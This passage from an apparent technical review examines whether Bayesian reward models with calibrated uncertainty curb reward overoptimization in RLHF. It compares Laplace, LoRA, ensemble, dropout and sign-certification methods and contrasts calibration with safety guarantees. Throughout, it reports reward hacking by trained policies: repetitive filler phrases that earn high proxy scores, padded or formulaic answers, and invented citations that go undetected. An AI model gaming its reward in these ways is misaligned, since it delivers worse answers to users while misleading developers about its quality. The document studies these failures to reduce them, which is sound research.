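In a large reward model, the Hessian over all the weights is far too big, so developers restrict the approximation to the last layer. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of features z, and the reward is θ · z. Let d be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison. As *RewardUQ* sets out, the Hessian and the variance of a response's reward are then

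H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + λI

variance = zᵀ H⁻¹ z

The sum runs over all comparisons, p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ is the prior variance of each weight. Each comparison reduces uncertainty in the direction in which its two responses differ. A comparison counts for 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. According to Hahami and colleagues, computing the variance adds one multiplication of a matrix by a vector. With 4,096 features, that takes about 17 million multiplications, which is a small amount of computation compared with running a model with billions of weights.

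Features that depend only on the prompt are the same for both responses and cancel in d, so comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty in their weights. The variance of a single response's score includes this uncertainty about the undetermined constant, but the variance of a difference, dᵀ H⁻¹ d, does not. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the last-layer posterior to the advantage, the amount by which a response's score exceeds the average for its prompt. This gives the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, in which case training would encourage a response that it should discourage. For instance, an advantage of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 16% chance of being negative.

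*RewardUQ* also drops the factor p(1 − p) from the Hessian. This factor changes whenever the model changes, so keeping it would require recalculating the whole sum after every update. Without it, each new comparison adds one term. But the factor is never larger than 0.25, so dropping it gives every comparison at least four times its proper weight. Where data are plentiful, the standard deviation is therefore at most half what the Laplace approximation would give. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant, as *RewardUQ* allows, can correct the overall scale, but the method still treats comparisons with near-even odds and those with nearly certain outcomes as equally informative.

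### Familiar features can hide a bad response

The last-layer variance depends on a response only through its features z, so two responses with the same features get the same score and the same uncertainty, however different the responses themselves are.

A reward model's features might capture tone, length and structure but not whether a cited study exists. An answer with an invented citation would then have the same features as an honest answer in the same style. If annotators have compared many answers in that style, the posterior assigns the answer with the invented citation a high reward with very little uncertainty, so a pessimistic rule barely lowers its score. More comparisons cannot separate the two answers while the features stay fixed, and they may reduce the posterior's uncertainty further.

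The Seaquest failure was less severe, because rerunning MCMC with one extra recording corrected it. The frozen features could therefore distinguish idleness from good play, and the posterior had only lacked the relevant comparison. If a feature is missing, the developer has to retrain the network, but cannot tell this from the last-layer posterior.

This weakness matters especially in RLHF, because policy training searches for responses with high scores. The last-layer variance detects responses whose features differ in a new direction from those in the comparisons, but it gives no protection against bad responses that the network maps onto familiar features.

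### Making more of the network uncertain

Yang and colleagues extended the posterior to weights below the last layer using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 17 million. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model this way and then applied the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights.

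The reward is not a linear function of these weights, so they used a linear approximation around the best-fit weights. The variance becomes gᵀ H⁻¹ g, where g lists how much the reward changes with a small change in each LoRA weight. In the last-layer version, g is z. With LoRA, two responses with the same final features can have different values of g, so the variance can be high for one and low for the other.

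The method still treats the original weights as known, and its linear approximation is accurate only near the best fit. Storage also becomes a problem again. LoRA on 64 such matrices has about 4.2 million weights, and their full covariance would take 70 terabytes. A large model therefore needs a further simplification, such as ignoring correlations between layers.

Variational inference is an alternative to the Laplace approximation. It approximates the posterior by taking a convenient family of distributions and adjusting its parameters to fit the data while staying close to the prior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it for a reward model built from non-negative hidden factors, whose exact posterior is intractable. It computes the distribution over these factors from the language model's features, which are again a single estimate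 with no uncertainty.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble does not require the Hessian. A developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, sometimes on different samples of the data. Each model reaches a different good fit, and the developer treats the models as if they were a few samples from the posterior. The models should give similar scores where the data determine the reward, but elsewhere their scores depend on their starting points.

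Training five models with 9 billion weights each takes a lot of compute, so the members of many ensembles share one language model and differ only in their LoRA weights or in a small scoring network on top. But if the shared features do not distinguish an invented citation from a real one, every scoring network on top of them makes the same mistake, and the ensemble shows no disagreement.

The members of a small ensemble can also agree for purely technical reasons. If each member is a single linear layer with the usual penalty on large weights, the fitting problem has only one solution, so members trained on the same data end up identical and the ensemble shows no uncertainty. *RewardUQ* uses small nonlinear networks and penalizes each one for moving away from its own random starting weights, so the members keep their initial differences where the data don't constrain the reward.

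Dropout needs only one model. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which helps prevent overfitting. To estimate uncertainty, a developer leaves dropout on after training, scores the same response many times with different units switched off, and measures the spread of the scores.

This spread is a poor substitute for epistemic uncertainty. If a linear layer drops each feature with 50% probability and doubles the rest to compensate, the variance of the reward is the sum of (θᵢ zᵢ)². This variance depends on the number of comparisons only through the weights, so once the weights have settled, a million more comparisons would not change it, whereas a posterior would keep narrowing.

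Brown and colleagues tried both alternatives on the Atari games. In three of the five games, dropout failed to expose the idle policy, which does nothing. In Breakout, it gave the idle policy a lower bound of 3,912, compared with 77 for a policy that actually scored 389. An ensemble of five gave the idle policy the lowest bound of any policy in four games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But the ensemble's bounds were a poor guide to how well ordinary policies played. In Beam Rider, the best of the partly trained policies got a smaller bound than the worst.

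### When the reward model keeps changing

The Laplace approximation requires more computation if developers refit the reward model repeatedly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) identifies three difficulties. Computing the Hessian takes a full pass over a growing dataset, and storing it takes space proportional to the square of the number of weights. The Hessian of a deep network's loss may also have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance matrix.

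Their experiments illustrate the first problem. They updated the reward model after every 200 comparisons, up to a total of 3,500. Recomputing the Hessian over all the data each time means processing 200 comparisons, then 400, then 600 and so on. After 17 updates, the system has processed 30,600 comparisons to use a dataset of 3,400. The total computation grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

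Cercola and colleagues computed the exact Hessian for the last layer only, which solves the storage problem. Because that layer is linear, the Hessian always has a valid inverse. Adding one term to the Hessian per comparison would also solve the first problem, but only if the features never changed. In their language-model experiment, training changed the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights, while the posterior covered only the roughly 512 weights in the last layer. Each update therefore altered the features of every earlier comparison and made the old Hessian out of date. The posterior also included no uncertainty about more than 99.99% of the trained weights.

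The method used this posterior to choose which pairs of responses to compare. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 58–60% of unseen preferences correctly, depending on the selection setting, compared with 56% when pairs were chosen at random. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5%, compared with 55% for random pairs, but this was a single run. That setting used a random draw from the posterior to pick the first response in each pair, but gave no weight to uncertainty when picking the second. Another reward model supplied the preferences, and Cercola and colleagues did not measure whether the policy improved.

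They also compared the method with a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian model whose computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. On a ten-dimensional test problem, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000.

### What nearly exact inference showed

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) examined more exact posteriors in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using small networks that classify images and film reviews. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's landscape, which lets it move much further per step than a random walk. Each small movement of the particle requires the whole dataset. They ran the method on 512 specialized processors, and for one image dataset it took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes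 through the training data.

Even then, separate runs agreed on most predictions but not on all the weights. The samples also fell in a region with a complicated shape, and a single Gaussian, such as the Laplace approximation, would miss most of it. Ensembles came closer to the nearly exact predictions than standard variational inference did.

The nearly exact posterior was more accurate than a large ensemble on ordinary test data, but it did worse on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. With heavy corruption, it did worse than a single conventionally trained network. RLHF creates a similar problem because training moves the policy's responses away from those that annotators compared. Image classifiers are only a rough guide to reward models, but the result is a reason to doubt that better inference alone would make scores reliable on unfamiliar responses.

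Izmailov and colleagues also re-examined the cold posterior effect. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that raising the posterior to a power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1, improves a Bayesian network's predictions. This concentrates probability around the best fits and understates uncertainty. If the exact posterior predicted worse than this artificially narrow one, something would be wrong with the model, the prior or the computation.

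Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images. The effect disappeared in their tests when they turned augmentation off. But *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that augmentation does not explain the effect in every model, that different priors and a better treatment of label noise reduce it, and that no full explanation exists. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits the data. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so using one can still be consistent with Bayesian inference.

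The most relevant finding for reward models comes from *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024). On film reviews, Gaussian approximations did much better at low temperatures, while sampling methods showed only a very mild cold posterior effect. This suggests that crude approximation is a major cause of the effect, and most Bayesian reward models use Gaussian approximations. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where agents with colder posteriors scored higher on a set of simplified Atari games.

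A developer who chooses the temperature for predictive accuracy may therefore remove much of the caution that the posterior was meant to provide. Cooling a Gaussian posterior to temperature T multiplies its variance by T. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the pessimistic rule ranked response A above response B because B's higher mean reward was much less certain. At any temperature below about 0.31, the same rule ranks B above A.

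## Do approximate Bayesian reward models stop reward overoptimization?

Approximate Bayesian reward models often reduce overoptimization but do not stop it. In most experiments, accounting for reward uncertainty produces better responses than relying on a single reward model. But the gains vary widely between models and tasks, and in one experiment a cautious ensemble produced a worse policy than no training. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that use another model in place of human judgement.

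### How a gold-reward experiment works

Gao and colleagues' method has become the standard test for overoptimization. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human labelers. It labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model, then scores the policy optimized against that proxy. Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of overoptimization. When they asked a policy they had trained for too long for an example of a company that gives back to the community, it kept repeating phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The proxy scored this response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

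Researchers optimize against the proxy using either reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, so it is easier to study, but it also optimizes less aggressively. It can make a response at most n times as likely as before, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.4 for n = 12,500. In one of the reinforcement-learning runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell. At that divergence, the policy's responses are typically around 10⁴³ times as likely as they were under the starting policy. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning may come from changes that don't affect the score, so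 the two figures are not an exact comparison of optimization pressure. Still, a reward model that resists overoptimization under best-of-n may fail under reinforcement learning.

### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model is a learned reward model with its own errors. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will seem to improve on both measures, and the experiment will not detect the problem. Results also depend heavily on the judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, three models compared the same trained policy's summaries with human-written ones and preferred the policy's 44%, 60% and 79% of the time. Every judge ranked the training methods in the same order, so these experiments are better evidence of which method works best than of how good the responses are.

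An uncertainty penalty must also be tuned, because it has at least one setting for its strength. The same study chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores on the evaluation prompts, but a developer training a real system has no gold model. The results therefore show what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings, and a developer may get worse results in practice.

### Ensembles and shared errors

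In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several proxy reward models on a gold model's labels and optimized policies against cautious combinations of their scores, such as the lowest score or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They concluded that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. For two of their three tasks, they used human preference data instead of a gold model's labels.

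Their experiment separated two sources of variety in an ensemble, the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

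On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. For summaries, the largest ones predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The human comparisons had not determined how to score the unusual responses that a search for high scores turns up.

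Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. When one model was used to select a response, other models from that run also scored it highly, while models from other runs scored it much lower. This gap persisted with larger models.

Penalizing disagreement among reward models corrects only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose each model's error on a response has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average score of k models then has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, while the expected variance among their scores is only 1 − ρ. With five models and ρ = 0.8, the error variance is 0.84, but estimating it from the models' disagreement gives 0.2. Adding another hundred models would lower the error variance only to 0.80.

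Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models still beat single reward models, and that ensembles from five pretraining runs beat ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. They checked this with a larger reward model and a separate language model that was not trained on the preference data. But neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

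### Laplace posteriors under best-of-n

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation over LoRA weights. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model 70 million and the gold reward model 7 billion. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then compared a single point estimate, a Laplace posterior, an ensemble, and an ensemble of Laplace posteriors. The methods that used a posterior subtracted a multiple of the reward's standard deviation or variance from its mean.

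With the point estimate, the gold score rose at first and then fell as n grew large. The uncertainty penalty gave considerably better gold scores. The penalty also grew with n, as intended, so the search was finding responses that were uncertain under the posterior. Ensembles clearly beat the single point estimate, and adding a Laplace posterior to each member improved them further. Subtracting the variance did about as well as subtracting the standard deviation, and perhaps slightly better when n was small.

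The proxy was about one-twentieth the size of the policy and one-hundredth the size of the gold model, whereas developers often build the reward model from a copy of the language model. Such a small proxy makes more errors, so a penalty has more to correct. The results also cover only best-of-n. Yang and colleagues mention a similar gain in RLHF in their conclusion but present no results for it.

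### A prior that favours fewer factors

In February 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* relied on the prior instead of a penalty. The model describes each response by the strengths of up to 1,024 hidden factors and gives each factor a weight that is the same for all responses. The reward is the sum of each factor's strength times its weight. Strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the prior pushes most of them towards zero. This is intended to give superficial features, such as length, weights near zero so that they stop affecting the reward.

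The gold-model test used best-of-n with 1,000 prompts and up to 405 responses per prompt. The ordinary reward model gave increasingly high scores to responses that the gold model rated lower, while the Bayesian model's scores stayed in line with the gold model's. At 405 responses, the KL divergence is only about 5, so the test applied less optimization pressure than Yang and colleagues' test. The gold model was also trained on the same collection of preferences as the proxies, so they are more likely to share errors.

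A separate test of superficial features used pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. On these pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 for the ordinary reward model to 0.12 for the Bayesian one. But the Bayesian model still scored the worse answer higher in most pairs. The ordinary model ranked only 33.6% of the pairs correctly, and the Bayesian model improved on this by just 2.7 percentage points, so both did worse than chance.

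The experiments also included reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy in 51% of their judgements, the original model in 31%, and neither in 18%. One expert favoured the trained policy by only 52% to 42%. Comparing the policy with the original model shows that training helped overall, but not that the Bayesian reward model led to less overoptimization than an ordinary one would have.

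It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from uncertainty. The method applies no uncertainty penalty, and its developers attribute the benefit to the sparse prior. Training gives the penalty for departing from the prior a weight of 0.00001, whereas the standard variational objective gives it a weight of 1 for the factors of an individual response. The spread of these factors is therefore a poor guide to the spread of a real posterior. A prior that favours few factors may also keep the wrong ones. If annotators often prefer longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so a sparse model is likely to keep it.

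### Protecting the direction of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from April 2026, focuses on advantages with the wrong sign, which make training reinforce bad responses. Here, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of a group of responses the policy wrote to the same prompt.

The method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last-layer weights would have to change to reverse the sign. If h is the list of a response's features, h̄ is the group average and A is the advantage, this distance is

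Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The formula holds because changing the weights by a distance ε changes the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the advantage's worst value for any weight change of that size.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at a distance of 2 from the average features and the second at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3, while the second becomes −0.5, so training discourages the second response. The method sets ε for each batch to reverse the sign of the advantage for a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments.

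The experiments compared SignCert-PO with ordinary reinforcement learning and three other safeguards. The first was Coste and colleagues' ensemble with a disagreement penalty. The second, AdvPO, maximizes the worst-case reward within a confidence region. It calculates this region from last-layer features and the reward model's training data, much as one would calculate a last-layer posterior. The third, BSPO, keeps the policy close to responses that the original policy could plausibly have written. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's response to a reference response.

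| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO did best in two of the three columns. The ensemble did so badly on summaries with Pythia that it ended below the starting policy. Its three members were smaller than the other methods' reward models, but replacing them with full-sized ones did not help. On summaries with Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning already worked well without a safeguard, the ensemble and AdvPO both did worse. The safeguards were most useful where the reward model was least reliable, and elsewhere they could hold back real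 improvement.

Much of SignCert-PO's advantage with Pythia came from avoiding a late collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have recovered most of the difference, but a developer would need something like a gold model to know when to stop. Refitting an ordinary reward model as the policy drifted was nearly as effective as SignCert-PO, with a result of 57.6% in a single run.

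SignCert-PO also failed to prevent the gold score from collapsing when the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001). With twenty times as much preference data, it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning at every setting tested, with results between 43% and 56% compared with 64%. These were single runs with an overfitted reward model, but they show that SignCert-PO can make results worse.

### The comparison with a Bayesian last layer

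SignCert-PO is not Bayesian, but the same study compares it with a last-layer Laplace posterior, which gives the advantage a standard deviation of

s = √((h − h̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (h − h̄))

The probability that the sign is wrong depends only on the ratio |A|/s. This ratio replaces Δ if the permitted weight changes form an ellipsoid shaped by the posterior instead of a sphere.

The sphere represents equal uncertainty in every direction of feature space, while the ellipsoid is narrow in directions that annotators' comparisons have tested thoroughly and wide in the others. Suppose two responses have the same advantage and are equally far from the average, but one differs in length, which annotators' comparisons have often tested, and the other in a rare style. SignCert-PO treats them alike, while the Bayesian version treats the first one's advantage as more reliable.

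The posterior should therefore give a better measure of reliability, but it requires the reward model's original training data, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have. The comparison is only mathematical, and the study did not train a policy with the Bayesian version. AdvPO, the nearest method in the experiments, did worse than SignCert-PO in all three columns. But AdvPO also uses its uncertainty differently, applying a single worst case to all responses, so the results do not show which measure of uncertainty is better.

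### Calibration before optimization

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) evaluated the uncertainty estimates themselves, comparing four methods: an ensemble of small scoring networks, a LoRA ensemble, dropout on a model trained with DPO, and a last-layer Laplace approximation (called a "Bayesian linear head" in the paper). It trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested their preference predictions on a separate benchmark.

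One measure was the expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions by their stated probability, then compare each group's average stated probability with how often its predictions were correct. If predictions of 80% are correct 70% of the time, that group's error is 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors, weighted by group size. A second measure uses the upper and lower bounds that each method puts on the probability, and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them.

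The study gives detailed results for two reward models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. With all four methods, both models had a calibration error below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. The low error for bounds is weak evidence that they are useful, because bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error but would give a developer no information. Low values were also likely because the study had rejected settings with a bound error above 0.01 on its validation data.

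The study also ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The linear head and the ensemble both depend on fixed features, and they did much better when those features came from a model trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when they came from a general language model.

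*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to measure the quality of the estimates separately from the complications of policy training. Its calibration figures therefore describe responses that no policy had optimized against the reward model.

### Does uncertainty still track error after optimization?

The most important test for RLHF is whether, after a policy has trained against the reward model's cautious score, the model is still uncertain about the responses it overrates. A reward model can be well calibrated on ordinary responses and still fail this test. Suppose 12,500 responses are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A stated standard deviation of 1 is right for a randomly chosen response, but the highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.9 on average.

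An exact posterior with the right prior and likelihood would not have this problem. The policy's choice depends only on the data, which the posterior already accounts for, and on chance, which carries no information about the true reward. The chosen response's true reward therefore equals its posterior mean on average. In the example, such a posterior would assign the equally good responses the same mean, despite the differences between their scores. If a policy repeatedly overoptimizes a posterior mean, the prior, the likelihood or the approximation must be wrong.

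Some indirect evidence suggests that uncertainty rises where reward models are less reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked a policy's responses during training. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. An ensemble would therefore have been more uncertain about the later responses. But the policy had trained against only one of those reward models. If training also penalizes disagreement, it favors responses that all the models overrate, and disagreement can't reveal those errors.

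*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to a direct test. At the start of training, the reward model agreed with the gold model more often about responses with a large Δ, so Δ predicted correctness. During training, the study compared Δ only with whether the sign survived random changes to all the reward model's weights, and that correlation held steady. Δ therefore continued to measure how stable the reward model's judgement was, but a stable judgement can be wrong, for instance if the reward model has learned a strong preference for a bad style.

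The same study also measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of the policy's own responses the same way. Averaged over training with Pythia, they agreed on 53% of pairs under ordinary reinforcement learning, barely better than chance, and on 63% with SignCert-PO at its best setting. SignCert-PO kept the policy among responses that the proxy ranked somewhat more accurately, but the proxy still misranked more than a third of the pairs.

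These studies support the claim that uncertainty-aware methods can reduce overoptimization, but they do not show that the uncertainty estimates remain trustworthy once a policy has optimized against them. None of the studies tested this directly by training a policy against an uncertainty-penalized reward, grouping its final responses by estimated uncertainty, and comparing each group's actual errors with the estimates.

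### Could better priors and more varied ensembles do more?

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that these experiments tested crude approximations. Most ensembles shared a pretrained model, most posteriors covered only a small part of the network, and most priors were simple Gaussians chosen for convenience. In support of this reply, Eisenstein and colleagues got better results just by changing the pretraining seed, *RewardUQ* by starting from better features, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* by changing the prior. Further improvement is possible in principle, since an exact posterior with the right assumptions would not be systematically wrong.

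Pretraining five models to get more variety costs five times as much as pretraining one, which is affordable for a 3-billion-parameter research model but prohibitive for the largest commercial models. A developer could instead combine reward models built on different companies' language models, which would vary the architecture and training text as well as the seed.

A better prior has to include some knowledge of which features of a response matter. A developer who knows that annotators overrate length can build that into the prior, but policies also learn shortcuts that nobody anticipated, such as OpenAI's goblins. If annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, every member of an ensemble trained on their choices will learn the same preference, however different the underlying language models are.

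## How does calibrated uncertainty differ from a safety guarantee?

Calibration describes how accurate estimates are on average. If a filter that estimates how likely each response is to be harmful is calibrated, then one in ten of all the responses it rates at 10% is harmful. A safety guarantee has to cover the responses that a system delivers. RLHF favours responses with high rewards, and a calibrated filter can still be badly wrong about how likely those are to be harmful.

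### What calibration averages over

Let f be the probability of harm that the filter assigns to a response. The filter is calibrated if, for every value p that it uses,

P(response is harmful | f = p) = p

Calibration applies to each group of responses with the same stated probability, and the true risk can vary widely within a group. Suppose that 1% of prompts ask about drug doses, that 10% of the responses to them are harmful, and that all other responses are harmless. Overall, 0.1% of responses are harmful, so a filter that rates every response at 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, although the risk for questions about doses is a hundred times higher.

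The expected calibration error is a coarse measure because it sorts predictions into bins, where errors in opposite directions cancel. *RewardUQ* also counts each comparison in both orders, with opposite labels. A reward model that gave each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred would therefore have a calibration error of zero, even though its predictions would contain no information about what people prefer.

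### Four kinds of statement about harm

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 responses to ordinary prompts, and experts find none of them harmful. The developer could make several kinds of probabilistic statement from this data, or try to prove a property without sampling.

| Statement | What is random | What it assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian credible interval | The harm rate | The prior and the likelihood | The harm rate is below 0.1%, with 95% probability |
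| Frequentist confidence bound | The sample | Independent samples from the relevant population | The upper bound is 0.1%, from a method that fails at most 5% of the time |
| Conformal prediction set | The sample and the new response | The new response comes from the same source as the sample | The set of labels includes the true one, with 99% probability |
| Formal verification | Nothing | The formal model matches the real system | No command outside an approved list ever runs |

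The first two examples give the same number for different reasons. The credible interval starts from a uniform prior, under which every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the developer also counted 7,000 clean responses from the previous model as prior evidence, the limit would fall to 0.03%. That figure would be misleading if the new model were worse than the old one.

The confidence bound needs no prior. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful responses just under 5% of the time, so higher rates are hard to reconcile with a sample that contains none. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular bound is correct.

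Conformal prediction gives each new response a set of possible labels. The developer takes a sample of responses with known labels and scores how badly each true label fits the model's prediction. For 99% coverage, the developer finds a threshold that about 99% of these scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the sample size. The set for a new response contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new response comes from the same source as the sample, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among the sample's scores. The set therefore includes the true label at least 99% of the time, even if the model is poor.

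A 99% coverage guarantee is an average. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which holds for each input. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a method that labels everything harmless has 99.9% marginal coverage and misses every harmful response. An unusual calibration sample can also cause errors on nearly all later cases without violating the guarantee (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

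Conditional coverage would solve the first problem, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact conditional guarantees are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. When inputs vary continuously, a filter with such a guarantee would have to label nearly every response both harmful and harmless.

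Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input. Nobody can prove that a chatbot's responses are never harmful, because harm has no adequate formal definition for text. A developer might still prove that a small program between the model and the computer blocks every command outside an approved list. The proof covers any command the model writes, including those caused by further training or an attacker. Its usefulness depends on which commands the list allows, and it assumes that the hardware works as described.

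### What search does to a calibrated probability

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 responses that pass a filter is harmful, and that this rate is correct for ordinary samples. A system draws 10,000 responses that pass the filter and delivers the one with the highest reward. On average, ten of them are harmful, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99995. If harmful responses always score higher than harmless ones, the system almost certainly delivers a harmful response.

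A weaker link between harm and reward is enough to cause problems. Suppose the rewards of harmless and harmful responses both follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is higher for harmful responses.

| Mean advantage of harmful responses | Chance that the delivered response is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 83% |

The filter is as well calibrated as before, and a new test on ordinary samples would again find one harmful response in 1,000. Limiting the search does bound the risk. With ten candidates, the chance that any is harmful is at most 1%, so the system delivers a harmful response at most 1% of the time, however it chooses among them. With 10,000 candidates, the same argument gives no useful limit.

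### The optimizer's curse and the Bayesian reply

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely to contain a favourable error. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 12,500 equally good responses is overrated by about 3.9 for this reason.

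Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst gives the true values a prior, updates it on the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means. They note that this can change the decision. Suppose the true values have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and option B has an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 3. The posterior means are 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

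As the previous section explained, an exact posterior with the right prior and likelihood stays correct after selection. A Bayesian can therefore attribute any failure to a wrong assumption or an approximation. The filter fails because it ignores the reward. Suppose harmful responses have a mean advantage of 2, as in the third row of the table. An exact posterior that included the reward would give a response with a reward of 0 a 0.01% chance of harm, and one with a reward of 4 a 29% chance. Its average over ordinary responses would also be 0.1%. Both forecasts are calibrated on ordinary responses, but only the posterior stays correct for the selected response.

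### Why this does not rescue practical systems

The Bayesian reply is correct, but developers cannot meet its conditions or check whether they have met them. The 29% depends on knowing that harmful responses have a mean advantage of 2. A developer who believed the advantage was 1 would give the same response a 3% chance of harm. To tell which value is right, the developer needs harmful examples, but 3,000 ordinary responses contain only about three. Their average reward has a standard error of 0.58, too large to distinguish an advantage of 1 from 2 with confidence.

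Data are scarcest where the search ends up. In this example, only about one ordinary response in 18,000 has a reward above 4, so the estimate there depends almost entirely on the prior and on the assumption that rewards are Gaussian. The choice of prior matters even in much simpler problems. Mudd and colleagues (2025) studied online experiments in which companies use the same data to choose a change and to measure its effect. Although each experiment has only one effect to estimate, they had to design their Bayesian correction to be less sensitive to the prior.

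Approximate posteriors add the errors described earlier. Tests on ordinary samples would not reveal them, because the responses that optimization favours are rare there.

Even an exact posterior is correct only on average over the prior. In the earlier example, the posterior gave a 73% chance that an annotator usually prefers candid answers. That figure is right across many annotators if half of them are of each type. If this developer's annotator is of the other type, the policy will still lean towards candour until more data arrive. A guarantee about the actual annotator has to hold in that case too.

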